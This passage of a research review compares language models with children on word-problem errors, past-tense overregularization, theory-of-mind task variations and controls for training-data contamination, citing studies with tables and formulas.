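The evidence on children is weakest for carrying. Most of it comes from sums presented outside word problems, and *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* notes that few studies have examined basic arithmetic difficulty within word problems. We also don't know how well the results extend beyond English. The Hungarian survey suggests that consistency bias extends beyond English, at least in children, but a language's structure can influence the carry effect.

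*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used results for individual test items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests pupils across the United States. It had models role-play classrooms of pupils with different abilities, then estimated the difficulty of each multiple-choice question from the simulated answers. The correlation between these estimates and the share of real pupils who answered correctly reached 0.75 in grade 4 and 0.82 in grade 12. The estimates are useful to test designers, but the questions differ in many ways at once, so the correlation can't show that any particular feature, such as inconsistent wording, is hard for both pupils and models. Giving Opedal and colleagues' pairs to a few hundred children would test that.

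### Newer models and problems that make no sense

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the matched pairs on newer models. The gaps in accuracy would probably be much smaller. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had found on classic tests of cognitive bias, though those tests did not cover word problems.

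Changing a phrase can still cause failures. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), the performance of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 fell by up to 60 percent after a small change to the conditions of an elementary-school problem. That change altered the problem itself, and the models apparently answered the familiar version. Consistency bias, by contrast, involves changes only to a problem's wording.

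Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of newer models on word problems in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. They gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and coded all 7,175 answers by hand. Of the problems, 213 were standard, meaning they need only the right operations on the given numbers. o3 solved all of these on every attempt, including 20 from PISA, an international test on which 15-year-olds had averaged 41 percent. A model that makes no errors on standard problems has no error pattern to compare with children's, so a rerun would need harder problems or a more sensitive measure, such as the probability of each answer.

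The remaining problems require some thought about the real world. In the most famous one, pupils must give the age of a ship's captain who has 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. In the original French study, 78 percent of first- and second-graders combined the numbers and gave an answer such as 36. The models usually declined to answer such questions. They did worse when the flaw was less obvious, and o3 calculated an answer to 29 percent of the nonsensical problems. On a set of classic problems that mathematics educators designed to trick pupils, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave acceptable answers 51 percent of the time and GPT-5 80 percent.

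Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that models, like many pupils, have become very good at solving word problems without making sense of them. They argue that a model never forms an idea of the situation because it generates text from probabilities. This doesn't follow, because next-word prediction describes a model's output and not the computation that produces it. In their own results, o3 took the real-world context into account in 85 percent of its answers to problems that depended on it, such as how many one-meter planks you can saw from 2.5-meter planks.

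*Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of system in almost the opposite way, as progress in simulating human abilities such as understanding a problem and organizing the steps. Correct answers to standard problems can't settle this disagreement.

The errors on nonsensical problems are more interesting, because pupils and models may make them for similar reasons. Pupils often know that their answer is absurd, but they have learned that a school problem always has an answer and that the teacher expects a number. Models are trained in a similar way. Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies of models and word problems, and found that the most popular problem sets consist mainly of standard problems with a single numerical answer. Researchers could test the parallel by warning both groups that some of the problems have no solution. If the errors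 arise only because pupils and models have learned to give a number, the warning should remove most of them. If they cannot tell that a problem makes no sense, the warning should help very little, or lead them to reject good problems too.

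## Do language models make children's past-tense errors?

Neural networks have been producing errors like "goed" since 1986, but not in the way children do. The first network to show the childlike pattern did so because of the order in which its designers presented the verbs. Later networks learned the past tense far better, but also made errors that children almost never make. The small language models tested most recently often failed to learn the correct forms at all.

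### Why "goed" looked like evidence for a rule

Psychologists describe children's learning of irregular verbs as a U-shaped curve, because accuracy starts high, dips and then recovers. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), set out three stages. At first a child uses only a few past-tense forms, perhaps "came", "got", "gave", "looked", "needed", "took" and "went", and mostly gets them right. In the second stage the child uses many more verbs, most of them regular, and starts saying "comed" or "camed" instead of "came". In the last stage, which takes years, the child returns to the correct irregular forms and still adds "-ed" to new verbs.

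The middle stage persuaded many linguists that children learn a rule. A child who says "comed" can't be copying adults, who almost never say it. Children in this stage also say "ricked" if an experimenter teaches them the invented verb "rick". Jean Berko, who ran the first such tests in 1958, took answers like this as evidence that a child unconsciously knows a rule.

The stages are less distinct than this description suggests. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that the same child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in one conversation. This is hard for the simplest rule account to explain, because its supporters often expect a child to acquire a rule suddenly, as McClelland and Patterson note. The dip in accuracy is also small on average, because most children get only a few percent of their irregular verbs wrong.

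### The 1986 network and its critics

Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a system with no rules in it could go through the same stages. Their network received the sounds of a verb's stem and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. It represented a word as a set of overlapping triples, so "cat" became start-*k*-*a*, *k*-*a*-*t* and *a*-*t*-end, and then broke the triples down into features such as voiced and unvoiced. Each feature combination had its own unit, and every input unit had an adjustable connection to every output unit. An output unit *i* switched on with probability

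$$P(a_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(net_i - \theta_i)/T}}$$

Here $net_i$ is the sum of the connection strengths from all the active input units, $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold, and $T$ sets how random the output is. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the program slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the program did the opposite.

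Every regular verb strengthens connections to the same few output features, and after enough of them the network will add those features to "come" as well, producing "comed", even though this procedure includes no rule about "-ed". More training on "came" then corrects the error.

Rumelhart and McClelland took a match to mean reproducing the three stages and some finer details, such as the order in which children master different kinds of irregular verb. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), agreed that the network's behavior resembled children's in these respects. They called the model a tour de force and wished other theories of language learning were as precise, but then criticized it in detail with eight numbered objections.

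The best-known objection concerns the training schedule. According to Kirov and Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on irregular verbs for a number of passes before adding many regular ones. The network got the irregular verbs right at first because it had seen little else, then began to overregularize once it trained on the regular ones too. Rumelhart and McClelland justified this order by saying that young children's early verbs are mostly irregular. Pinker and Prince replied that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech children hear stays constant, and cited evidence against an early skew toward irregulars in the verbs children understand or use. If they were right, the U-shape came from the schedule and doesn't explain children's errors.

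The network also performed poorly, and Pinker and Prince estimated that it favored the correct past tense for only about 67 percent of verbs. Its representation gave two different words of the Australian language Oykangand, *algal* and *algalgal*, the same set of triples, while "slit" and "silt" had none in common. The network also turned "ping" into "pang", although children rarely treat a regular verb as irregular.

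The network also produced "ated". Pinker and Prince argued that children say this only when they mistake "ate" for the stem, which the network could not have done because its input was "eat". The recordings of Brian weaken this objection because he said "droved" even though he already knew "drive".

Many linguists took the critique as proof that neural networks could not explain language. Pinker and Prince later wrote in a letter that they had never claimed such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back at the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won.

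### Better networks and adults' invented verbs

Kirov and Cotterell reopened the question with an encoder-decoder, a type of network developed for machine translation. One half reads the stem sound by sound and the other writes out the past tense the same way, so the network doesn't need triples. They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept the mix of regular and irregular verbs the same throughout training.

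Kirov and Cotterell's network got 99.8 percent of its training verbs right. On verbs it had not seen, it scored 98.9 percent for regular ones and 28.6 percent for irregular ones, and all its errors on the irregular ones were overregularizations such as "throwed". Kirov and Cotterell call this humanlike, but the match is weak because the network had never been trained on "threw", and any sensible learner would add "-ed" to an unfamiliar verb. Children say "throwed" even after they have said "threw", and this is the behavior that needs explaining.

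Kirov and Cotterell found no overall U-shape during training, but their network switched between forms of some verbs before settling on one. For "cling", it produced "clinged" on its 5th pass through the data, "clung" on the 11th, "cling" on the 13th, "clinged" again on the 14th and "clung" on the 18th. Earlier researchers had seen similar switching in children and called it a micro U-shape. But the first form that Kirov and Cotterell list for each of "cling", "mislead" and "fly" is overregularized, so the early correct period of a U-shape is missing.

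They also compared the network with people's responses to invented verbs. In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked adults for the past tense of verbs like "rife" and counted how many said "rifed" or "rofe". The network's probabilities had a rank correlation with these counts of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.36 for Albright and Hayes's own program, which learns explicit rules and weights them by reliability.

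This result did not hold up when the network was retrained. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies with different random seeds, which set the starting strengths of the connections, and used two slightly different verb lists. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with the adults ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell had reported only one network, whose correlations were fairly high by chance.

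The correlations are unstable because, for nearly every verb, the networks give almost all the probability to one past-tense form. For the invented verb "nold", one copy gave "nolded" a probability of 98.7 percent and the next most likely form, "nelt", 1.2 percent. The correlation therefore depends on tiny differences in probability that vary with the seed.

Corkery and colleagues then tried a fairer comparison. Each copy of the network might correspond to one person, in which case only the group of copies should match the group of adults. They trained 50 copies and sampled 100 answers per verb from each. The correlation with the adults was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The copies also used irregular forms too often. For "chind", their most common answer was "chound", while the adults' was "chind" itself.

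The rule-based program fitted the adults better than the networks did on six of eight measures. Its lead came entirely from the four measures that use adults' ratings of how acceptable a form is, all of which it fitted better. On the four that use what adults actually said, the program fitted better on two and the networks on two.

Stopping the training early improved the fit, with average correlations of 0.47 and 0.50 after ten passes. But a model of an English speaker also has to get real irregular verbs right, and at that point the networks did so for only 6.5 percent of them.

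None of these correlations involve children, who respond to invented verbs quite differently from adults. In Berko's study, adults readily offered "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling", but 83 of 86 children said "glinged" or refused to answer, so a network that matched the adults perfectly would have been a poor model of the children.

### Training on what children hear

Kodner and Khalifa (2022) organized a competition, *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, to test whether systems make the same kinds of error as children after a similar amount of experience. Three teams entered neural systems, which were trained on 100 to 1,000 verbs from American parents' speech in CHILDES and then had to inflect 600 other real verbs. The table gives results after training on 1,000 verbs.

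| | CLUZH | HeiMorph | OSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct past tense, ignoring minor spelling errors | 91.2% | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Irregular verbs with a regular past ("buyed") | 83.7% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| Regular verbs with an irregular past ("plew" for "plied") | 2.5% | 6.5% | 1.6% |

All three systems overregularized, as children do. But a program that added "-ed" to every verb would have scored 92.8 percent, better than any of them, so a system can overregularize on this test without knowing much about English.

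The systems differ from children in the last row. Children treat regular verbs as irregular less than 0.2 percent of the time, but the systems turned "spike" into "spake" and "beep" into "bept", and one answered "whought" for "whiz". The rates are not strictly comparable, because the children's figure comes from everyday speech, full of verbs whose past tense they had heard many times, while the systems had never seen the past tense of any test verb. Berko's children are a better comparison, and hardly any of them can have treated "gling" as irregular. On eight real verbs ending in "-ing", HeiMorph and OSU also added "-ed" every time, but CLUZH did so only four times.

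The systems also learned "-ed" faster than children do. They used it productively after 100 verbs. Children begin to do so at around three, and by that age two well-studied children had each used more than 300 different verbs.

German is a harder test than English because its nouns have five common plural patterns: *-e*, *-(e)n*, *-er*, *-s* and no ending. Kodner and Khalifa judge the systems broadly consistent with children because the systems learned the common endings first and *-er* and *-s* later. But children most often overuse *-(e)n*, followed by *-e*, while the paper's tables show that after 600 nouns, each system wrongly used *-e* between 45 and 51 times and *-(e)n* only 9 to 18 times.

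Arabic was the hardest language for the systems. Some Arabic nouns take a suffix in the plural (a "sound" plural), while others change internally (a "broken" plural), as when *kitāb*, "book", becomes *kutub*. In the vast majority of their errors, children add a suffix to a noun that has a broken plural or use the wrong suffix. Only about half of the systems' errors were of these two kinds. In the rest, the systems invented a broken plural or chose the wrong one. The training nouns came from newspapers because suitable transcripts of parents' speech weren't available, so some of the difference may be due to vocabulary.

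These networks seem to persistently overuse irregular patterns. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) compares people with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented Spanish verbs. In the pattern it studies, certain verb forms share an irregular stem, such as *pongo* ("I put") and *ponga* (its subjunctive), and neither sound nor meaning explains why. As the title indicates, the transformers applied the pattern too widely, while people had not fully learned it.

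### Small language models and "writed"

All the networks above were trained on an artificial task: given a stem such as "go", return an inflected form such as "went". Children don't learn verbs this way. In *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models on running text, where "went" appears in ordinary sentences.

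The main training text was about five million words of American child-directed speech, in which less than half a percent of past-tense verbs were overregularized. For comparison, the team used Wikipedia and a mixture of the two. They trained two sizes of nanoGPT, which predicts text from left to right, and BabyBERTa, which fills in gaps using the words on both sides. The models had between 8.5 and 30 million parameters, and the team trained each with five random seeds.

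The test had 1,000 sets of three sentences:

- **Correct:** John wrote this article.
- **Stem plus "-ed":** John writed this article.
- **Past plus "-ed":** John wroted this article.

The team recorded which version a model gave the highest probability at intervals during training. They counted a verb only if both its stem and its correct past tense had already appeared in the training text. This is better than testing unseen verbs because an error now means favoring a form like "writed" after training on "wrote".

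Averaged over all verbs, the models' results did not match children's. Accuracy dipped in the nanoGPT models that process text letter by letter, but most of them started at about 50 percent correct or lower, and they finished close to chance. BabyBERTa chose overregularized forms more than 80 percent of the time for nearly all of its training.

The best match came from one of eight verb classes, which contains "bring", "buy", "catch", "have", "make" and "teach". When trained on child-directed speech, nanoGPT favored the correct forms of these verbs between about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, the overregularized forms until about 4,000, and then increasingly the correct forms again. Haga and colleagues regard this as a true U-shape and a better imitation of children than Kirov and Cotterell's.

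There are several reasons to be cautious about the U-shaped curve. Before step 1,000 the model favored the wrong forms, a stage that children don't have, and its preferences were still fluctuating at the end. With eight verb classes, one curve may resemble a U by chance. The verbs with the clearest curves, in this class and others, were ones whose past tense is spelled much like the stem, such as "make", "come" and "read". Children have to learn that the vowel in "read" changes, but the two forms are spelled the same, so the model had no change to learn.

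The errors are also far too common. Even when Brian overregularized most often, he used more correct forms than overregularized ones, so a model that overregularized at his rate would never score below 50% on this test.

At the end of training, nanoGPT still favored the overregularized forms in five of the eight verb classes, and did so about 90 percent of the time for "build", "bend" and "spend". Like children, it got verbs that never change, such as "hurt" and "shut", mostly right throughout training. Children make fewer errors on the forms their parents use most, but a verb's frequency in the training text correlated only moderately with nanoGPT's accuracy (0.42) and negatively with BabyBERTa's.

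Haga and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on too little text, or that the test may be partly responsible. Many of the test sentences contain no word like "yesterday" to indicate that the verb should be in the past tense. A model that processes text letter by letter may then give "writed" a high probability because it begins with the common word "write".

A separate test was which error the models made. Children who overregularize mostly say "writed" at first, and forms like "wroted" become more common as they get older. NanoGPT favored "writed" throughout training, even for the verb class with the U-shape. BabyBERTa generally favored "wroted", except when trained on Wikipedia. That version shifted from "writed" to "wroted" as children do, but showed no U-shape, so no model reproduced both the U-shape and the change in errors.

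The results also depended on how the models divided words into tokens. The team mainly used single letters, the closest written equivalent to the sounds a child hears. They also tried a standard tokenizer, but it stored many past-tense forms as one token, so a model might be unable to detect "walk" and "-ed" in "walked". Forcing the tokenizer to split inflected forms raised the share of correct choices, but only to around 60 percent. It also showed the model where the ending begins, which children have to discover for themselves.

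### A model without a neural network

Before children say "goed", many go through a stage of saying "I drop the ball" about something that has already happened. Barak, Harmon and colleagues (2023), in *When Children's Production Deviates From Observed Input*, reproduced this stage with a statistical model that has no neural network. It treats each verb it hears as a stem, an ending and a tense, and can store combinations that often occur together as ready-made fragments. The probability of reusing fragment *f* is

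$$\frac{n_f - a}{N + b}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of times the model has used that fragment, $N$ is the total for all fragments, and $a$ and $b$ are constants (0.5 and 100 in this study). When $N$ is 900, a fragment with 300 uses has a probability of about 30 percent, and one with 5 uses has a probability below half a percent. Common combinations therefore become ever easier to produce.

The team simulated ten children from 18 to 60 months old, using verbs from child-directed speech. About 72 percent of these verbs are bare forms like "drop", and only a quarter of past-tense verbs end in "-ed". The model soon stored the bare form as a fragment, but took much longer to connect "-ed" with the past. For a while, it was at least as likely to produce "drop" as "dropped" for a past event, although the adult speech in its input never used bare forms of regular verbs this way. During this period,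 it was still more likely to interpret "dropped" than "drop" as past. Young children also understand the ending before they use it consistently.

Barak and colleagues also ran two other versions of the model. One began with "-ed" already linked to the past and never went through the bare-form stage. The other stored each stem together with its ending and never learned to favor "-ed" for the past. The childlike errors appeared only when the model had to learn the link between ending and meaning. This comparison is more informative than a U-shape in a single network because it identifies the assumption that produces the errors. The match with children is still only in the order of the stages, not in how often they make each error.

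An earlier version of the same model, by Timothy O'Donnell, reproduced several features of overregularization, and Barak and colleagues report that theirs does too. A U-shape alone can't show that children learn as a neural network does, because a model built from explicit grammatical pieces can also produce one. The bare-form stage would be a useful further test for language models. Haga and colleagues could not detect it because their sentences included only "wrote", "writed" and "wroted". Adding "John write this article yesterday" would show whether a small language model goes through that stage too, and whether the stage comes before "writed".

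## How do you rule out that the model has read the test or its results?

Researchers can largely rule this out by training the model themselves on text they have searched. For a commercial model, whose training text is secret, they can only make it less likely. Training text can overlap with a study in four ways, not just by including the test questions, and a control for one often doesn't address the others.

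| What the training text contains | How it can create a match with children | How it can hide a match | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test items and their answers | The model recalls the answers, so its score resembles that of children who can do the task | The model solves problems it would otherwise fail, as children do | New items |
| Reports of how children answer | A model playing a child repeats the reported mistake | The model recognizes a famous trap and avoids it | Results from children that nobody had published when training ended |
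| Adult text with the same bias | The model copies adults, who share the bias with children | Adults' habits drown out a childlike pattern | Biases that adults lack, or training text in which researchers vary the bias |
| Children's own errors | The model copies "goed" | The model says "goed" from the start, so an early correct period never appears | Deleting the errors and training again |

Reports of children's answers matter most when a model plays the role of a child or estimates what children know. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, explain how to use models to rate words for properties such as familiarity or the age at which people learn them. Their models' familiarity ratings correlated with people's at about 0.8, and at 0.9 after fine-tuning. They advise researchers to check a model against existing human ratings. But if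 the model was trained on those ratings, a high correlation may only show that it memorized them.

Children's errors are rare in what adults say to them. They make up 0.49 percent of the past-tense verbs in the speech used to train the small "writed" models, or about 0.65 percent of the irregular ones if three quarters of the verbs were irregular, as in the data that Barak and colleagues used. A model that only copied this rate would err much less often than children, whose median rate is 2.5 percent.

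CHILDES transcripts include the children's speech, so a model trained on whole transcripts may have seen Adam's errors before researchers compare its errors with his. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) makes a similar point about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 could have copied a form like "thinked" from its training text, so producing that form is weak evidence of overregularization.

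### New items and the size of the drop

The simplest control is to write new items, as Opedal and colleagues did with their word-problem generator. A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that didn't exist when it was trained, though it may still recognize the type. New items also don't correct for the habits of the adults who write published problems, such as rarely using inconsistent wording.

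Another option is to use items that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. If pupils take a new national test in May, a model whose training text ends in January can't have seen the questions or their results. However, test writers often reuse old problems with new numbers, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. The next generation of models may also have trained on the test.

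A model that does worse on new items has not necessarily memorized the old ones, because the new items may simply be harder. To find out, researchers can give both sets to children who have seen neither. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Published items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's correct answers | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| Model's correct answers | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
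| Another class has the same most common wrong answer as these children | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Model's wrong answer is these children's most common one | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The new items are 6 points harder for children. If they are also 6 points harder for the model, familiarity with the published items accounts for the rest of its drop:

$$(88 - 70) - (70 - 64) = 12 \text{ points}$$

The last two rows show the same subtraction for errors. Familiarity adds 10 points to the match with children's errors, perhaps because the model has read which mistakes children make on the published items.

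With 100 items in each set, the margin of error on the model's 18-point drop is about 11 points, so a real study would need several hundred items per set. The subtraction also assumes that a harder item lowers the children's and the model's scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when either score is close to 100 percent.

A drop in a model's accuracy on reworded questions is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to 56.4 percent on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5 percent when descriptions replaced key names. They take this as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording. But no people answered the reworded questions,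 which may have been harder than the originals. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its score rose by 9 points on them, so the rewording must have changed more than familiarity.

### The bag of popcorn

The best-known case of a result on a children's test that stopped holding after a small change involves false beliefs. In one standard task, a child learns that a container holds something other than what its label suggests, and has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. Children generally begin to pass such tasks at about four. Younger children tend to name the real contents, as if everyone knew what they know.

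In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed written versions of theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed details of the stories so that the original answers were no longer right, but GPT-3.5 continued to give them.

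| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 98% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it is full of chocolate | 87% |
| The cat is *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around the room when he returns | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
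| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

We would expect these answers from a model that has memorized the classic stories, but not from a young child. A three-year-old would probably say, correctly, that Sam thinks the transparent bag contains popcorn.

However, the failures have other possible explanations. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, gave GPT-4 fourteen stories about transparent containers, 20 times each. It chose the right one of two answers only 20 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then added one piece of information at a time:

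- Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference.
- If the character also looked at the container, accuracy rose to 40 percent.
- If she looked at it and recognized what was inside, accuracy rose to 90 percent.
- If she looked at it and recognized what it said, accuracy was only 27 percent, so the extra length can't explain the improvement.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often fails to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize its contents. A model that could only recite the classic story would not have responded so strongly to one clause stating this explicitly. But familiarity with the story may still make the usual answer so probable that only an explicit statement overrides it. Researchers could check this with stories that require the same inference but look nothing like the classic task.

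Tiny details of a prompt can also change the result. When Ullman made the bag transparent and asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 correctly favored popcorn. An earlier version of his paper reported that it favored chocolate, apparently because the prompt contained a double space between two sentences.

Altered stories can be harder for people too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an experiment in which people did worse on them, though not as badly as models. The story with the transparent bag requires some physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs, and a model might fail at either. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend measuring how people do on altered items instead of assuming that people get them all right.

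Ullman apologized to future researchers in a footnote because publishing his variations would probably help later models pass them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote new stories on the same principles for newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude. The models got most of the stories right. But they all scored zero when the container was transparent or the object was on top of the container, except GPT-5, which got half marks for the transparent containers.

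De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. The models would also fail if they gave the answer to a familiar story instead of the changed one. In one failure, Claude's summary of its reasoning called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. There were only two questions for each kind of change. Only models answered them, so we don't know how many people would have given the expected answers.

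### Searching for the test

If a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the test. The most thorough example concerns reading times, which larger models tend to predict less well than smaller ones. One suspected reason was that the larger models had memorized the passages used in the experiments. A memorized word has low surprisal, even if people reading the passage for the first time slow down at it, so having the passages in the training text would make the model look less like human readers than it otherwise would.

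Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found that the effect was not due to the models having read the test passages in training. They measured the longest run of tokens that each passage in five sets of reading data shared with two bodies of training text: the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models, and an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Complete passages turned up from only one of the five sets, mostly fewer than ten times each.

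They then trained three models of different sizes on 21 billion tokens that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well in all five sets. Training the same models further on the passages themselves made the predictions worse, especially for the larger models. Overlap can therefore exaggerate the disadvantage of large models, but the disadvantage also appears without overlap.

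This is strong evidence because Oh and colleagues both removed the overlap and added it on purpose. However, their models had at most 162 million parameters, and much larger ones may memorize more from a single exposure. Oh and colleagues also searched only for exact matches, which suits long passages better than children's tasks. Such a search will find "The dogs bark" in any large body of text by chance, but it will miss a word problem with new names and numbers even if the model has trained on hundreds like it.

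Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training text, so researchers use indirect methods. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8 percent because the results contained both the correct answer and much of the wording. They also hid either a wrong answer option or a word in the question and asked the models to restore it. They flagged an average of 72.5 percent this way.

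The second figure is probably much too high because it is based on the assumption that a model would almost never restore a hidden word by chance. Language models learn to predict words from their context, so they can often restore one without having seen the test. The method would be no more reliable for children's tests. If the hidden option for 52 − 27 is 35, a model could work it out from the smaller-from-larger bug. A better baseline would be the model's success on questions that are certainly new.

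Wu and colleagues used another indirect method in CogGym. They showed models without internet access the materials from published experiments and asked for the papers' titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Open-weight models almost never gave the exact title.

Recognizing a study did not significantly predict a better fit to its human data. For each of those three models, the correlation between fit and how close the model came to the right title was only 0.10 to 0.12. With roughly 150 experiments, though, the margin of error is about 0.16 either way, so familiarity may still have helped a little. A model might also have absorbed a study's findings without being able to name the paper.

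### Choosing the training text

Training a model from scratch gives researchers the most control over its training data. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) uses the English part of CHILDES, about 26 million words. The corpus's grammatical annotations let researchers identify the constructions of interest without relying on error-prone software. Training only on CHILDES rules out exposure to psychology papers, though the training data may include children's errors.

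Researchers can also remove something from the training text, retrain the model and see what changes. Padovani, Jumelet and Matusevych (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, removed information about either syntax or which words occur together. Disrupting the syntax made models worse at learning verb meanings whatever they trained on, but the effect was smaller for speech than for written text. It was about as small for speech between adults as for speech to children. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the smaller effect to how people talk to children.

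The same approach would show whether a model copied "goed" from its training text. Researchers could delete every overregularized verb from the text and retrain the model. If it still favored "goed", it must be generalizing. As a control, they should also delete the same number of ordinary sentences from another copy of the text, because any deletion changes how often the model sees each verb. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar experiment for agreement errors like "he go", which are common in child-directed speech. Removing or correcting them might improve a model's grammar.

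The most radical option is to remove the language altogether. Commercial models show some of the same biases as people when choosing between gambles, but they may have read about those biases. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, avoided this by training a small model, Arithmetic-GPT, on a million equations and no words. The equations were of the kind needed to calculate the expected value of a gamble:

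$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of an outcome and $x_i$ is what it pays, so a 50 percent chance of $100 is worth $50. In one version of the equations, the team distributed the numbers as in everyday life, where small amounts and probabilities near 0 or 1 are the most common. In another, they spread the numbers evenly. They also made versions with corrupted answers, in which the sign was wrong half the time. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each version accounted for, in two datasets on gambles and two on choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

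| Training equations | Gambles, larger dataset | Gambles, smaller dataset | Soon or later, smaller dataset | Soon or later, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday numbers | 70.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 96.1% |
| Everyday numbers, corrupted answers | 61.4% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| No training | 21.0% | 28.4% | 10.8% | 21.1% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on everyday numbers produces the most humanlike model. In these results the advantage is small, at most 4 points, and it disappears in the last dataset. Correct answers made a much bigger difference. The model's internal representation of numbers is better evidence for their conclusion. After training on everyday numbers, the model distorted probabilities much as people do, while the other versions showed less humanlike distortions.

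The study did use human data in one step. Arithmetic-GPT never chose between gambles itself, so the team described each problem with almost a thousand numbers taken from inside the model, then fitted a formula to predict people's choices from them. With so many numbers, even an untrained network accounted for some of the variation in those choices. The choices came from adults, but the design would work for children. For example, researchers could vary how often the training sums require a carry and see which version of the model makes the same mistakes as children.

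### What no control settles for closed models

With a closed model, researchers can't search the training text or remove anything from it, and new items may not stay new for long. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn of "training away", in which a company updates its model on the items researchers sent it, so that the model passes those items without reasoning any differently. They recommend openly accessible models, which researchers can keep unchanged.

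Many of these models are only partly open. As Conde and colleagues explain, anyone can download LLaMA or DeepSeek, but their developers have not published the training text. The developers of Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus have published theirs, though these models perform less well. Research on false beliefs has often relied on closed models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tests 41 open-weight models, criticizes earlier work for drawing general conclusions from a few closed models.

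A closed model may have trained on a study's findings even if it can't name the study, and one that does well on new items may have learned the bias from adults. A closed model can still be useful for prediction. Researchers could record its answers to new items before testing children on them, so that it could not have trained on the results. If the answers matched, the model would have predicted those children's answers correctly, but it might have done so by drawing on published research about similar items, and the researchers couldn't check whether it had.

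## Is a shared error a human-like bias or a weak model's failure?

A model can look childlike just by being bad at a task. Suppose it gets each step of a word problem right 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are random. It will solve 80 percent of one-step problems but 41 percent of four-step ones. Children also find longer problems harder, so the model and a class of children would do worst on roughly the same problems, even if the model's wrong answers looked nothing like theirs. A model that fails to follow long instructions, or guesses when a problem is too hard, can give the same false impression.

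These failures are capability limits, because the model cannot do the task whatever feature the researcher varies. A model shows a human-like bias when a feature that shifts people's errors, such as the wording of a comparison, also shifts the model's errors while everything else stays equal. Five tests help to distinguish such biases from capability limits.

| Test | A model that is merely weak | A model with a human-like bias |
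|---|---|---|
| Change one feature in matched pairs | Does about equally badly on both versions | Does worse on the version that people find harder |
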